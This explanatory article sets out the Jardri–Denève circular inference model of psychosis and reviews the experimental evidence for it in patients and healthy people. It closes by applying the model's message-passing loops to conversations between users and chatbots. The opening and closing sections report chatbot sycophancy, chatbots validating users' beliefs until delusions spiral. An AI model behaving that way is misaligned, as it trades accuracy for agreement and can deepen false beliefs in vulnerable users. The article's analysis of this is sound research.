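# The Jardri–Denève circular inference model of psychosis and belief loops between people and chatbots

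## How the model works: one piece of information counted many times

Circular inference is a computational model of psychosis, a state in which a person loses contact with reality through hallucinations (perceiving things that are not there) or delusions (fixed false beliefs). The psychiatrist Renaud Jardri and the neuroscientist Sophie Denève proposed it in *Circular inferences in schizophrenia* (2013). In their model, the brain interprets its surroundings by passing messages between its regions. Inhibition, the damping of one nerve cell by another, normally stops a message from returning to the region that sent it and being treated as new information. When inhibition fails, the brain can count the same weak evidence several times and form a firm belief from it.

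Recent papers on chatbots describe a similar loop. "AI psychosis" is a press label, not a diagnosis, for delusions that appear or worsen during heavy chatbot use. In *Characterizing the spiral*, Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) instead use the term "AI-associated delusions" for persistent false beliefs that take shape through sustained interaction with the chatbot. The most commonly suspected cause is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and validate its user even when that makes it less accurate. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) attribute sycophancy partly to training, in which human raters tend to give higher scores to answers that confirm what they already think. They describe a user who voices a suspicion, receives validation and returns more convinced. The stronger version of the belief then becomes part of the text that shapes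 the chatbot's next reply. Good reasoning may not be enough to prevent this. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated a user who weighs evidence perfectly and found that even this user could spiral into delusion.

In such a conversation, the chatbot repeats the user's own view, which then looks like a second opinion. Jardri and Denève describe a similar process between regions of a single brain. But they were writing about brains, not conversations, nine years before the release of ChatGPT, and the comparison holds only as far as the two mechanisms match.

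### Priors, evidence and log-odds

The model belongs to a family of theories that treat perception as reasoning under uncertainty. Notredame, Pins and colleagues (2014), in *What visual illusions teach us about schizophrenia*, illustrate this with someone deciding whether there is a tree ahead. The prior is how likely the person thinks a tree is before looking, which is high in a forest. The sensory evidence, or likelihood, is how strongly the image on the retina favours a tree over no tree. Bayes' theorem combines the two into a posterior, the belief after looking.

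Suppose the walker puts the odds of a tree at 4:1 before looking, and the blur ahead is twice as probable if a tree is there as if it is not. By the theorem, the posterior odds are the product of these two figures, 8:1, or a probability of about 89%. Modellers usually work with the logarithm of the odds, called the log-odds, because independent pieces of evidence can then be added. In base 2, each unit is one doubling of the odds, so the prior contributes 2 and the blur contributes 1, for a total of 3. Log-odds of zero mean even odds, and negative log-odds mean that a tree is less likely than not.

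The addition is valid only if the pieces of information are independent. If the same blur is counted three times, the total becomes 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 5, the odds are 32:1, and the walker is 97% sure of a tree without having seen anything new. Circular inference is a theory of how such repeats might get into the sum.

### Belief propagation and its exclusion rule

A real scene involves many related unknowns. The presence of bark makes a tree more likely, and the presence of a tree makes a forest more likely. Modelers often represent these unknowns as a network, in which each node stands for one unknown and each link for how closely two of them are related. The time needed to calculate exact probabilities for every node directly grows exponentially with the size of the network.

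Belief propagation, an algorithm that dates back to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's 1988 work, breaks inference into local steps. Each node starts with whatever outside information it has and adds the messages from its neighbours. The sum is its current belief. It then sends each neighbour a message about what this implies for the neighbour's question. The nodes repeat this until the numbers stop changing.

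Under the exclusion rule, a node sends its neighbour everything it holds except what that neighbour sent to it. Otherwise, after the bark node sent a message to the tree node, the tree node would send back a belief that included that message, and the bark node would add in its own information again. In a network without closed rings, the rule is enough to make the final beliefs exactly right.

For unknowns with two possible values (tree or no tree) the rule fits on one line. In the notation of Bouttier, Jardri and Denève (2024), in *Circular Belief Propagation for Approximate Probabilistic Inference*, slightly simplified, it reads:

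M(i→j) = f(B_i − a·M(j→i), J_ij)

M(i→j) is the message from node i to node j. B_i is the belief at node i, the sum of its outside evidence and all the messages it has received. M(j→i) is the message that came the other way, from j to i. The number a is the cancellation, the share of that incoming message which node i removes before replying. J_ij is the strength of the link, which the paper also describes as the trust between the nodes, and f is a function that shrinks the message when trust is limited. (The paper measures messages and beliefs in half log-odds, which makes no difference to the example below.)

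When a = 1, the node removes the neighbour's whole message, which is correct belief propagation, and when a = 0 it removes nothing. The 2013 model keeps this algorithm but lowers a. *Perceptual multistability*, a 2025 review by Safavi, Rolland and colleagues, including Jardri, defines circular inference as the case where a is below 1, so some redundancy remains after each exchange and the network counts messages too many times.

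### Two nodes and a hint at 2:1

The smallest network that shows the effect has two nodes with full trust between them, so that f passes messages on unchanged. Node 1 has outside evidence at odds of 2:1. Write E for its log-odds, which is 1 in base 2. Node 2 has no evidence at all. The beliefs are then

B_1 = E + M(2→1)

B_2 = M(1→2)

Each node subtracts a times what it received before it replies. If r = 1 − a stands for the part of the echo that slips through, the messages are

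M(1→2) = E + r·M(2→1)

M(2→1) = r·M(1→2)

Putting the second line into the first gives M(1→2) = E / (1 − r²), and therefore

B_1 = E × (1 + r / (1 − r²))

With a = 1, r is zero and B_1 equals E. Node 1 stays at 2:1, or 67%, and node 2 correctly settles at the same odds because it has received the network's only piece of evidence. With a = 0.5, the bracket is 1 + 0.5/0.75, or about 1.67, so the odds at node 1 are 2 to the power 1.67, about 3.2:1 (76%). With a = 0.1, the bracket is 1 + 0.9/0.19, or about 5.74, and the odds are about 53:1 (98%).

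At a = 0.5, the surplus builds up round by round. Node 1 sends its one doubling to node 2. Node 2 has nothing of its own to add, so it should send nothing back, but it removes only half of what it received and returns the other half. This raises node 1 to 1.5, and the next two rounds raise it to 1.625 and 1.656, approaching 1.67. Each round adds less than the one before, so the belief settles, but at too high a value. It grows without limit only at a = 0, where the nodes remove nothing.

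Full trust is an extreme assumption. In the formula of Bouttier and colleagues, f(x, J) = arctanh(tanh J · tanh x), and no message can exceed the strength of the link that carries it. If the two nodes agree nine times in ten, a message can never be worth more than odds of 9:1, however sure its sender has become. The growth then levels off much sooner:

| Cancellation a | Node 1, full trust | Node 1, link that holds 9 times in 10 |
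|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2:1 (67%) | 2:1 (67%) |
| 0.5 | 3.2:1 (76%) | 2.6:1 (72%) |
| 0.1 | 53:1 (98%) | 4.1:1 (80%) |
| 0 | grows without limit | 5:1 (83%) |

So, at least in a network this small, missing cancellation turns a weak hint into near-certainty only if the receiving node also treats the link as highly reliable.

### Excitation, inhibition and the direction of the loop

Jardri, Duverne and colleagues (2017), in *Experimental evidence for circular inference in schizophrenia*, explain what the cancellation a would correspond to in the brain. The cortex forms a rough hierarchy, with areas that register simple features such as edges at the bottom and areas that represent objects and situations at the top. Most long-range connections in the human brain run both up and down this hierarchy and are excitatory, meaning that activity at one end raises activity at the other. Two areas that excite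 each other could therefore count the same information repeatedly, like the two nodes above. On this account, inhibition normally prevents this by cancelling any excitatory input that is predictable and so redundant, including an area's own signal on its way back. The cancellation a represents how well inhibition does this, and it falls when the balance shifts towards excitation.

The idea that nerve cells compute anything like this is still a hypothesis. Leptourgos, Denève and Jardri (2017), in *Can circular inference relate the neuropathological and behavioral aspects of schizophrenia?*, argue that the framework is compatible with a variety of theories about what goes wrong in the brain tissue. The framework therefore doesn't depend on any single brain chemical, but support for one of those theories is only weak support for circular inference in particular. *Circular inference predicts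 nonuniform overactivation and dysconnectivity in brain-wide connectomes* reports a more specific consequence from a simulation on networks modelled on the brain. The loops caused excess activity as well as excess confidence, and the excess activity was uneven across the network.

A loop can begin at either end of the hierarchy, and the 2013 model gives each direction its own cancellation factor. In a descending loop, a prior travels down, excites a sensory area, and comes back up as if the senses had supplied it. For example, expecting a tree slightly activates the areas that respond to bark, and the brain then treats that activity as evidence of bark. Jardri and colleagues describe this as a tendency to "see what we expect". In an ascending loop, sensory evidence travels up, activates a high-level interpretation, and comes back down as if it were a prior expectation, which produces a tendency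 to "expect what we see".

If someone expects a room to be at 20 degrees and an equally reliable thermometer reads 24, the best estimate is 22. If an ascending loop counts the reading three times, the estimate moves to 23. If a descending loop counts the expectation three times, it moves to 21. If both are counted three times, the estimate stays at 22, but its variance is a third of what it should be, so the person is far too confident in it. Notredame and colleagues describe the same pattern in general terms. One faulty loop makes a belief biased and overconfident, while two equally faulty loops make it overconfident but not biased. An independent survey, *A Review on Neural Network Models of Schizophrenia and Autism Spectrum Disorder* (2019), reports that equally impaired loops "are still able to arrive at a proper inference". That seems correct for the estimate itself but not for the network's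 confidence in it.

Descending loops have a further effect when evidence arrives piece by piece. Bouttier, Deneve and Jardri (2019), in *Confirmation Bias is explained by Descending Loops in the Cortical Hierarchy*, derived an updating rule in which the current belief leaks into each new observation before the two combine. An observation that agrees with the belief then moves it further than an equally strong one that disagrees. In their model descending loops are both necessary and sufficient for this confirmation bias. (The paper's loop parameter runs the opposite way from a: zero is correct inference and larger values are worse.)

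### What Jardri and Denève derived for psychosis

Jardri and Denève argued that one fault, too little cancellation, accounts for several features of schizophrenia that look unrelated. The most direct example is the false percept. Sensory areas are always somewhat active, and in a network with loops, random activity can build up into the firm impression of an object or a voice. Leptourgos and colleagues (2020), in *Hallucinations Under Psychedelics and in the Schizophrenia Spectrum*, later proposed that ascending loops should produce hallucinations in a single sense, such as the voices common in schizophrenia, while descending loops should produce experiences that mix the senses, as some psychedelic drugs do. They describe the link between descending loops and psychedelics as purely theoretical.

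The arithmetic already shown produces overconfidence, which the 2013 paper connects with how patients respond to choices between uncertain options. Delusions need a further explanation because they are usually beliefs about what causes what. In the paper, the faulty network learns "unshakable" causal relationships between unrelated events. Roughly, a network has to learn its links from its own beliefs about what occurred together. If those beliefs are inflated, a coincidence can pass for a strong regularity, and the new link gives later messages another path to echo along. This would explain both how a delusion starts and how it becomes established, which a theory of momentary misperception does not do.

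The model's remaining prediction is that people with schizophrenia should be less susceptible to some illusions, and they are. This prediction is odder than the others, which makes it a more useful test. In the hollow-mask illusion, healthy viewers look into the concave back of a mask and see an ordinary face bulging outwards, because their prior expectation, learned from a lifetime of seeing faces, outweighs the depth cues. An ascending loop over-counts the depth cues, so the prior loses relative weight and the viewer correctly sees the mask as hollow.

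But the evidence on illusions is mixed. Notredame and colleagues report that two groups of researchers studied illusions in which the surroundings distort a target, and found weaker effects in patients for features such as contrast, size and orientation, but ordinary effects for brightness. Safavi and colleagues point to a different difficulty. Patients rely less than other people on the built-in tendency to see an ambiguous cube from above, which fits ascending loops. Yet when each eye receives a different picture, their perception tends to switch between the two more slowly than usual, which looks more like too strong a prior. The model can accommodate both findings by assigning different loops to different patients or tasks, but then it describes the results more than it predicts them.

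### How it differs from predictive coding

The better-known Bayesian theory of psychosis is predictive coding. In it, higher brain areas send predictions down, lower areas subtract them from the input, and only the remainder, the prediction error, travels up to correct the belief. Each error carries a weight that depends on its precision, the brain's estimate of how reliable the signal is. In the temperature example the weight is one half, so the estimate starts at 20 and moves towards the reading by half of the 4-degree error.

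On this theory, psychosis comes from setting the weight wrongly. Too much weight on errors makes ordinary sensations seem significant and in need of explanation, and a delusion supplies the explanation. It is disputed whether hallucinations come from giving priors too little weight or too much. *The Predictive Coding Account of Psychosis* (2018) lays out evidence that the priors are too weak relative to the signals of inner speech, and evidence that they are too strong. The 2019 review describes a simulation in which a model bird listened to its own song with the last chirps missing. With normal precision, it briefly "heard" the first missing chirp and registered a large error. When the modellers reduced the precision of its higher-level beliefs, it stopped anticipating the song properly. When they also lowered sensory precision to compensate, its perception broke down completely, with hardly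 any error to correct it. They compared the result to auditory hallucination.

Inhibition plays a different role in predictive coding than in circular inference. In predictive coding, the prediction itself is the inhibitory signal, so when inhibition fails, part of the input is left unexplained and the estimate is biased. In circular inference, the messages in both directions are excitatory and inhibition removes only the echo, so when it fails, the network counts the same content again. In *Circular inference*, Denève and Jardri (2016) reviewed the strengths and weaknesses of both theories as explanations for hallucinations, delusions and reduced susceptibility to illusions.

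The two schemes may differ less than this contrast suggests. Notredame and colleagues call them algorithmically similar and suggest that the main difference may be whether the variables are continuous quantities or yes-or-no questions. For a single estimate such as the room temperature, counting the reading three times gives the same answer as overrating its precision threefold. Jardri and colleagues found a way to distinguish circular inference from at least the simple form of weighting. If a person merely trusts the prior and the evidence to different degrees, neither can shift the log-odds by more than its face value, and the effect of one does not depend on the other. Loops allow larger shifts and make the two effects depend on each other. Jardri and colleagues designed their experiment on patients to detect this difference, though it provides stronger evidence against a simple weighting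 rule than against the full hierarchical theory.

### The same algorithm turned round

In the 2024 paper, Bouttier and colleagues used the cancellation for the opposite purpose, to make inference more accurate. The exclusion rule guarantees correct beliefs only in networks without closed rings. In a ring, a message can leave node 1, pass through nodes 2, 3 and 4, and return to node 1 from a neighbour that never received it directly from node 1. The rule does not exclude this message, so ordinary belief propagation double-counts even with a = 1. Circular Belief Propagation therefore gives each link its own cancellation, which can be above or below the standard value, adds a few other scaling factors, and learns them all to offset the errors caused by the longer rings. On random nine-node networks, ordinary belief propagation did reasonably well when links were sparse but failed badly on some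 networks once about 30% of the possible links were present. Circular Belief Propagation stayed close to the true probabilities even when every node was connected to every other.

One of the two learning methods doesn't need to be given correct answers. The researchers fed the network pure noise, so any correlation between what a node receives from a neighbour and what it sends back must come from the loops. The node adjusts its cancellation until that correlation disappears. This method was less accurate than training against known probabilities, but it scaled to a network of 784 nodes, which the researchers used to restore images of handwritten digits with half their pixels blanked out.

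The paper classes the 2013 model as a special case of this algorithm, with the other scaling factors left at 1, and describes it as a way of impairing belief propagation. It also acknowledges that the 2013 model was motivated only by the intuition that too much excitation lets information reverberate, and did not follow from any principle of good inference.

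## What experiments on patients and healthy people found

The 2013 model simulated what missing inhibition would do to a network, so it could not show whether patients reason that way. Jardri and colleagues tested this in 2017 with a variant of the beads task, in which people see beads drawn from one of two jars and work out which jar it is. People with psychotic symptoms tend to decide after fewer beads and with more confidence, which is known as jumping to conclusions. The new version was meant to separate the evidence on the screen from what the person already expected as possible sources of that confidence.

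### The Fisher task

In each trial, a fisher has caught a red fish, and the participant judges which of two lakes it came from. Two baskets appear for one second, and their relative sizes give the prior, which is how much the fisher prefers each lake. Two lakes then replace the baskets, each holding 50 fish, some red and some black. The sensory evidence is the proportion of red fish in each lake. These proportions mirror each other, so if 80% of the fish on the right are red, 20% of those on the left are. The participant answers by clicking on a semicircular scale that runs from certainty about the left lake, through "I don't know", to certainty about the right. With equal baskets and 80% red fish on the right, the correct answer is 80% for the right lake.

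Twenty-five patients with schizophrenia and 25 healthy controls of similar age, sex and education each did 240 trials. The researchers then tested which of three models best reproduced the participants' answers. All three models use log-odds, where L_p is the prior, L_s is the sensory evidence and L_c is the participant's confidence.

Simple Bayes adds the two sources at face value:

L_c = L_s + L_p

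Weighted Bayes lets a person distrust either source:

L_c = F(L_s, w_s) + F(L_p, w_p)

F(L, w) = log[(w·e^L + 1 − w) / ((1 − w)·e^L + w)]

The weight w runs from 0.5, where the person ignores the source, to 1, where the person trusts it completely. F limits how much a source can contribute, like the function f in the message equation.

The circular inference model adds an echo, I, to both sources before the person weighs them:

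L_c = F(L_s + I, w_s) + F(L_p + I, w_p)

I = F(α_s·L_s, w_s) + F(α_p·L_p, w_p)

Here α_s is the strength of the ascending loop and α_p that of the descending loop. Over-counting grows as α rises or as the cancellation a falls, so correct inference means α = 0 and a = 1. With full trust in both sources, the equation reduces to L_c = (1 + 2α_s)·L_s + (1 + 2α_p)·L_p, so a person with α_s = 1 counts the evidence from the fish three times.

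The table gives each model's predicted confidence in the right lake when the baskets are equal. The settings, which are only for illustration, are 0.9 for both weights, 2 for α_s and 0 for α_p.

| Red fish in the right lake | Simple Bayes | Weighted Bayes | Circular inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 60% | 58% | 79% |
| 80% | 80% | 74% | 96% |
| 90% | 90% | 82% | 97% |

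A slight majority of red fish is enough to make the circular reasoner fairly sure, and further evidence then adds little. On a graph of confidence against evidence, both in log-odds, this gives an S-shaped curve that is steep in the middle. Simple Bayes gives a straight line with a slope of 1. Under weighted Bayes, the slope near even odds is 2w − 1, which can't exceed 1 however much the person trusts the fish. A slope above 1 therefore rules out both simple and weighted Bayes.

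The echo also makes the effect of the fish depend on the baskets. If the baskets strongly favour one lake, their echo pushes the total into the flat part of the S, where the fish make less difference. Under the other two models, the curves for different basket sizes run parallel.

### Results in patients and controls

Both signs appeared, most clearly in the patients. Small differences between the lakes produced large differences in confidence. A few patients with the strongest fitted loops chose one end of the scale or the other, apparently at random, even when the lakes were identical. Jardri and colleagues reproduced this by adding a very small amount of noise to the evidence, which the loops then amplified.

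They compared the models with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that is lower for a closer fit and higher for each additional free parameter (a number adjusted to fit the data). Circular inference scored 1,220, weighted Bayes 5,293 and simple Bayes 8,464. One objection is that a model with four free parameters per person will naturally fit better than one with two or none. The BIC penalty partly answers this, but BIC only ranks the models included in the comparison. A person who exaggerates on the scale would also produce a slope above 1, without any loop. Exaggeration alone would leave the curves parallel, though, so the dependence between fish and baskets is the better evidence for loops.

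The controls also showed some circularity. Their answers were fairly close to those simple Bayes predicts, but the circular inference model fit them better than weighted Bayes (−4,730 against −4,313, where lower is better), and only a minority of controls behaved like ideal Bayesian reasoners. Jardri and colleagues concluded that moderate circular inference is not necessarily a sign of illness.

The groups differed mainly in the ascending loop, which was much stronger in patients. The descending loop was no stronger in patients (P = 0.99). Patients also gave less weight to the baskets (the prior) and slightly more to the fish. Poor memory may explain the low weight on the baskets, which were no longer visible when people answered. Patients did worse on a working-memory test, and across the whole sample, scores on that test correlated with the weight on the baskets (r = 0.29) but not with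 the strength of either loop.

In some trials all the red fish were in one lake, so the baskets were irrelevant. Controls ignored the baskets, but patients' confidence still shifted with basket size. This fits less well with the fitted model, in which patients underused the baskets. The researchers left these trials out of the fit because conclusive evidence has infinite log-odds, and dealt with them separately.

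### Which symptoms went with which loop

Among the patients, stronger ascending loops correlated with more severe delusions (r = 0.61) and hallucinations (r = 0.47). Stronger descending loops correlated with more severe negative symptoms (r = 0.51), such as emotional withdrawal and lack of spontaneity. Disorganised thinking correlated with both kinds of loop. Symptoms of depression and excitement correlated with neither, which suggests that the strength of the loops doesn't just reflect how ill someone is.

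With 25 patients, these estimates are imprecise. An observed correlation of 0.61 is compatible with a true one anywhere from roughly 0.3 to 0.8. Jardri and colleagues also tested several parameters against five groups of symptoms and some individual symptoms. They corrected for multiple testing, but the link between ascending loops and overall positive symptoms (additions to ordinary experience, such as delusions and hallucinations) only just reached the conventional threshold, at P = 0.05. They had chosen the sample size in advance from pilot data on confidence ratings, and a sample large enough to compare confidence between two groups can still be too small to determine which symptoms are linked to which loop.

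The link with negative symptoms is also hard to derive from the theory, since seeing what one expects seems more likely to produce hallucinations than withdrawal. The researchers interpreted the link to mean that negative symptoms arise partly because prior beliefs overcome the evidence. They predicted that patients with mainly negative symptoms would therefore be at least as susceptible to visual illusions as healthy people.

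### The marble task

A second group, based mostly in Aarhus, tested the model on information from other people. *Integration of sensory and social information during decision making in schizophrenia* (Simonsen, Fusaroli and colleagues, 2018) described the design and first results, and *Taking others into account* (2021) gave the full report. Thirty-five patients with schizophrenia or the related schizoaffective disorder and 40 controls guessed the colour of the next marble from a jar. Each participant saw a sample of eight marbles, the guesses of four other people, and whether those people were confident. The others had their own samples, which the participant couldn't see, so their guesses were independent evidence.

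Circular inference again explained both groups' results best, this time against three alternatives. Compared with controls, patients gave their own sample too much weight, counted it too many times, and gave too little weight to the other four. In the early analysis, the groups differed by 0.30 in over-counting, in the model's units (95% interval 0.12 to 0.47), and by −0.29 in the weight given to other people (−0.42 to −0.13). Differences in working memory, intelligence or antipsychotic medication did not easily explain the results.

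The model's best support is that a separate team found the same main effect with a different task and a somewhat larger sample. But their results did not confirm the 2017 division of symptoms, which linked negative symptoms to the descending loop. In the marble task, over-counting of direct experience was instead associated with most negative symptoms as well as most psychotic ones. The researchers proposed a single fault behind both. If first-hand experience counts for too much, a person may form false beliefs and also lose interest in what others think.

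The four other people never responded to the participant, so any loop was within the participant's own mind. *Folie à deux as a cusp catastrophe in coupled active inference* treats reverberation between two people as a separate, complementary mechanism.

### Ambiguous cubes and healthy viewers

If healthy controls show some circularity when they reason about fish, they might also show it in ordinary perception. In *Circular inference in bistable perception*, Leptourgos, Notredame and colleagues (2020) tested people with the Necker cube, an ambiguous line drawing that seems to flip between a view from above and one from below. People usually favour the view from above, and this preference served as a built-in prior. The researchers varied the evidence by shading the cube to favour one view, and varied the prior by giving people different information beforehand. One group was told, correctly,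 that most people see the cube from above, a second was told the opposite, and a third was told nothing. A fourth group saw a tilted cube, for which the usual preference doesn't apply. After excluding ten outliers, the researchers had 55 participants, who each reported what they saw at 750 sound signals.

The false instruction weakened the preference for the view from above and made the shading matter more. A Bayesian observer would show only the first effect. The circular model also predicts the second, because its curve is S-shaped. The false instruction cancels part of the built-in prior and brings the total back towards zero, where the curve is steepest. The true instruction pushes the total further into the flat part, which would explain why it had almost no effect.

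The objection about extra parameters is weaker here because Leptourgos and colleagues fixed both loop strengths at 1, leaving circular inference and weighted Bayes with six free parameters each. Circular inference still fit better. When they repeated the comparison 55 times, leaving out a different person each time, its BIC was always better by more than 4.5 points, and in 48 cases by more than 6, which they count as strong evidence. But they had to estimate the strength of the shading and of the instructions from the same answers used to compare the models, whereas in the Fisher task the experimenters set the proportions of fish themselves. The models also described group averages, not individuals. When the researchers allowed the groups to differ in how they turned a belief into a response, circular inference was only marginally better in some comparisons.

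Leclercq, Szaffarczyk and colleagues (2024), in *Conspiracy beliefs and perceptual inference in times of political uncertainty*, tested the cube on a much larger sample of 623 healthy people in the United States, Britain and France, before and after a divisive political event. Their version of the model describes perception over time. When the cube briefly disappears, a Bayesian observer should gradually lose confidence in the last view, but people tend to see the same view again when the cube returns. In the model, a descending loop repeatedly feeds the current interpretation back to itself, which maintains it while the cube is gone.

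The researchers then compared the fitted parameters with scores on a conspiracy-belief questionnaire. Before the event, people who gave more weight to sensory input scored slightly higher (ρ = 0.098). Later, people with higher scores amplified the prior more strongly. The researchers interpreted this as a shift from searching for an explanation to holding on to one. This is an interesting idea about how a belief hardens, but the first correlation accounts for about 1% of the variation between people. The sensory weight in this model also isn't an ascending loop, so that correlation isn't evidence of over-counting.

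### The null result for autism

Researchers have linked autism, like schizophrenia, to impaired inhibition. If too little inhibition produces loops, autistic people should show them too. Angeletos Chrysaitis, Jardri and colleagues tested this in *No increased circular inference in adults with high levels of autistic traits* (2021). They ran a 130-trial version of the Fisher task online with 176 people, 21 of whom reported an autism diagnosis. Neither loop was related to autistic traits or differed between participants with and without a diagnosis. The data were eight to nine times more probable if loops were unrelated to traits than if they were related. The evidence that the two groups did not differ was weaker, with a ratio of three to four. The sample contained few people with very strong traits, and nobody verified the diagnoses.

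Over-counting may be specific to schizophrenia, which would make it more useful as an explanation of psychosis. Alternatively, poor inhibition may lead to circular inference less directly than the theory assumes. Angeletos Chrysaitis and colleagues, who include both founders of the model, suggest that the imbalance may affect different parts of the brain in the two conditions. That would reconcile the theory with these results, but only if researchers can specify in advance which parts matter.

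To check their method, the researchers simulated participants with known weights and loop strengths, then tried to recover those values from the simulated answers. The recovered weights correlated with the true ones at above 0.9, but the loop strengths did so at only 0.54 to 0.71. An individual's α is therefore a rough estimate, at least with 130 trials, which makes real correlations harder to find.

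The other problem concerns the form of the loop. A variant in which each source echoes only into itself fitted the new data better:

L_c = F(L_s + F(α_s·L_s, w_s), w_s) + F(L_p + F(α_p·L_p, w_p), w_p)

This variant still over-counts, but its curves are parallel. When the researchers reanalyzed the 2017 data, they found that the original model, in which the sources contaminate each other, had performed better mostly because of the patients. The two versions did equally well among controls. The researchers speculate that healthy people have a weak or local imbalance that spreads through the hierarchy in schizophrenia. The steep slope is then the main evidence of loops in the healthy participants in the Fisher task, but a habit of exaggerating on the scale could produce much the same pattern.

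They also raise a more basic doubt about the model's assumption that the brain handles baskets as high-level context and fish as low-level sensory input. Both are pictures on a screen that people have to reason about. Participants may give more weight to whatever they saw last, which in this task was always the fish. This recency effect would look the same as over-weighting sensory evidence. It wouldn't by itself produce a slope above 1, but it could account for part of the difference in weights.

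### Looking for the loop in the brain

Behaviour alone can't show that inhibition has failed. The fitted equation is a simplified substitute for a network with too many unknowns to estimate, and α_s describes a person's answers rather than measuring their nerve cells. Leptourgos and colleagues wrote in 2020 that there was no unequivocal evidence linking circular inference to an imbalance of excitation and inhibition, and that other brain mechanisms might produce the same behaviour.

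*Functional connectivity and glutamate levels of the medial prefrontal cortex in schizotypy* (2023) reports a first attempt to close the gap. The researchers gave the Fisher task and brain scans to 18 people with high and 18 with low schizotypy, a tendency towards mild psychosis-like experiences. The high-schizotypy group differed in the model's parameters, in glutamate (the main excitatory transmitter) in the medial prefrontal cortex, and in how activity there varied with activity in other regions. All of these differences were associated with over-counting of sensory evidence. This is what the theory predicts, but 36 people is a small sample for so many measures. Researchers also can't tell from the amount of glutamate in a region whether inhibition there is removing echoes. The 2021 online study had found no link between delusion-like beliefs and either loop, although few of its participants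 scored high on such beliefs.

Drug experiments could show more than comparisons of people who already differ, because they change the brain's chemistry. For example, they could test the proposal that psychedelics and schizophrenia produce hallucinations through different circuits, which *A canonical microcircuit for estimating Excitation/Inhibition (E/I) balance* lists as a question for future work.

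### Hallucinations and over-strong priors

In 2017, Jardri and colleagues concluded that psychotic symptoms are linked to over-counted evidence and not to dominant prior beliefs. The findings hardest to reconcile with these results come from research on hallucinations, where Cassidy, Balsam and colleagues reported nearly the opposite in *A Perceptual Inference Mechanism for Hallucinations Linked to Striatal Dopamine* (2018).

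Participants heard two to four tones, then a target tone that almost always lasted 700 milliseconds, and reproduced the target's length. The earlier tones created an expectation, so most people perceived the target as closer to the average length of those tones than it was. When the earlier tones varied a lot, the expectation was less reliable and should have had less influence. In 16 unmedicated patients, those with more severe hallucinations adjusted less for this variability (a correlation of 0.70 in absolute value). Other symptoms showed no such link. People who released more dopamine in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, also adjusted less. Amphetamine, which raises dopamine, reduced the adjustment too, but only in people who had adjusted strongly without it.

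Cassidy and colleagues' study is even smaller than the Fisher experiment, and patients as a group didn't differ from controls. Its advantage over the 2017 study is that patients were tested off medication, and most had never taken antipsychotics. Patients in the 2017 study were taking antipsychotics at an average dose equivalent to about 20 mg of olanzapine a day.

Jardri and colleagues' paper contains a partial answer. The length of a tone is a continuous quantity, so what looks like too much trust in a prior could be the effect of a descending loop. But in their data, hallucinations went with the ascending loop. To explain both experiments, the model needs an ascending loop for judging fish and a descending loop for hearing tones, and it doesn't yet predict which task will produce which loop.

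Perhaps neither source is consistently too strong. *Bayesian accounts of perceptual decisions in the nonclinical continuum of psychosis* reports that people with more psychotic-like experiences used both priors and evidence less precisely. In *Multisensory perceptual and causal inference is largely preserved in medicated post-acute individuals*, patients with schizophrenia combined sights and sounds much as healthy people did. They gave more weight to the more reliable signal and relied less on the combination when the two disagreed too much to share a cause. These patients were on medication and past the acute phase, so their inference might have been different during an episode. Still, a general failure to cancel echoes should have affected such a basic task at least slightly, unless the failure comes and goes with the symptoms or affects only some kinds of judgement.

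## From loops in one brain to loops between a user and a chatbot

In *A normative approach to radicalization in social networks* (Bouttier, Leclercq et al., 2024), Jardri, Denève and two co-authors applied their model's message-passing equations to people instead of brain areas. Each person is a node, and each friendship is a link whose strength represents trust. A person's degree of belief about a yes-or-no question, such as whether abortion should be legal, is the sum of what they have learned for themselves and what their friends tell them.

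### Opinions in a network of friends

The paper compares three ways of talking. In the simplest, Robert tells Anna everything he believes, including what he got from her. This is called no cancellation (a = 0), and the researchers doubt that people ever talk like this, since we usually tell friends things they don't already know. In the second, Robert leaves out what came from Anna. This is correct belief propagation, which the paper uses as its model of human conversation. It still goes wrong if they have a mutual friend, Susan, who passes Anna's view on to Robert, because he then repeats it to Anna as if it were new. The third, Circular Belief Propagation, corrects for such loops.

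The researchers simulated 200 people and gave each one a random hint, typically strong enough to move someone from 50% to about 45% or 55%. The hints favoured neither answer overall. After 100 rounds of ordinary belief propagation, most people were at least 99% sure of their answer. Sometimes everyone reached the same extreme opinion, and sometimes the population split into two opposed camps. Most of these beliefs were stronger than all the hints in the network combined could justify. In other runs, the hints favoured one answer. More evidence then led more people to that answer, but those who still held the wrong one remained just as sure, and anyone who switched went from one extreme to the other.

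Bouttier and colleagues repeated this using the real connections in part of Facebook (3,959 users and 84,243 links) and part of Twitter (81,306 users and 1.34 million links). Tightly knit groups settled on opposite extremes, and the users with the most connections became the most extreme. The hints and opinions were simulated, so the result describes how opinions would develop in these networks if people reasoned by this rule. It doesn't measure what actual users believe.

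Their remedy is to decorrelate the messages by removing the part of each one that the recipient's own earlier messages would predict. The algorithm also scales down a person's belief when the incoming messages agree more than independent sources would. With both corrections, opinions stayed moderate, and people with the wrong answer grew less sure as evidence against it came in. For real social networks, the researchers suggest showing users how polarized their surroundings are, or ranking posts by how unpredictable they would be to the reader. They describe the solution as theoretical for now.

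### A chat as a network of two

A chat between one user and one chatbot has no Susan in it. With only two nodes there is no ring, so the exclusion rule would be enough to keep beliefs correct. For over-counting to occur, the rule itself has to fail, as it does in Robert's first way of talking. A sycophantic chatbot comes close to this, because it gives users back what they have just said. The parts of the model then correspond to a chat as follows:

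| In the model | In a chat |
|---|---|
| Outside evidence | What the user has seen or read elsewhere |
| Message from node 1 to node 2 | The user's message |
| Message from node 2 to node 1 | The chatbot's reply |
| Cancellation a | The share of the user's own view that the chatbot leaves out of its reply, or that the user discounts on reading it |
| Strength of the link | How reliable the user takes the chatbot to be |

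*Playing with the dials of belief* (Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues, 2026) offers the closest counterpart to the strength of the link. It treats chatbot replies as testimony. On this account, how much a reply changes someone's beliefs depends on how reliable the chatbot seems. Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues hypothesise that a warm tone and a memory of earlier chats make it seem more reliable.

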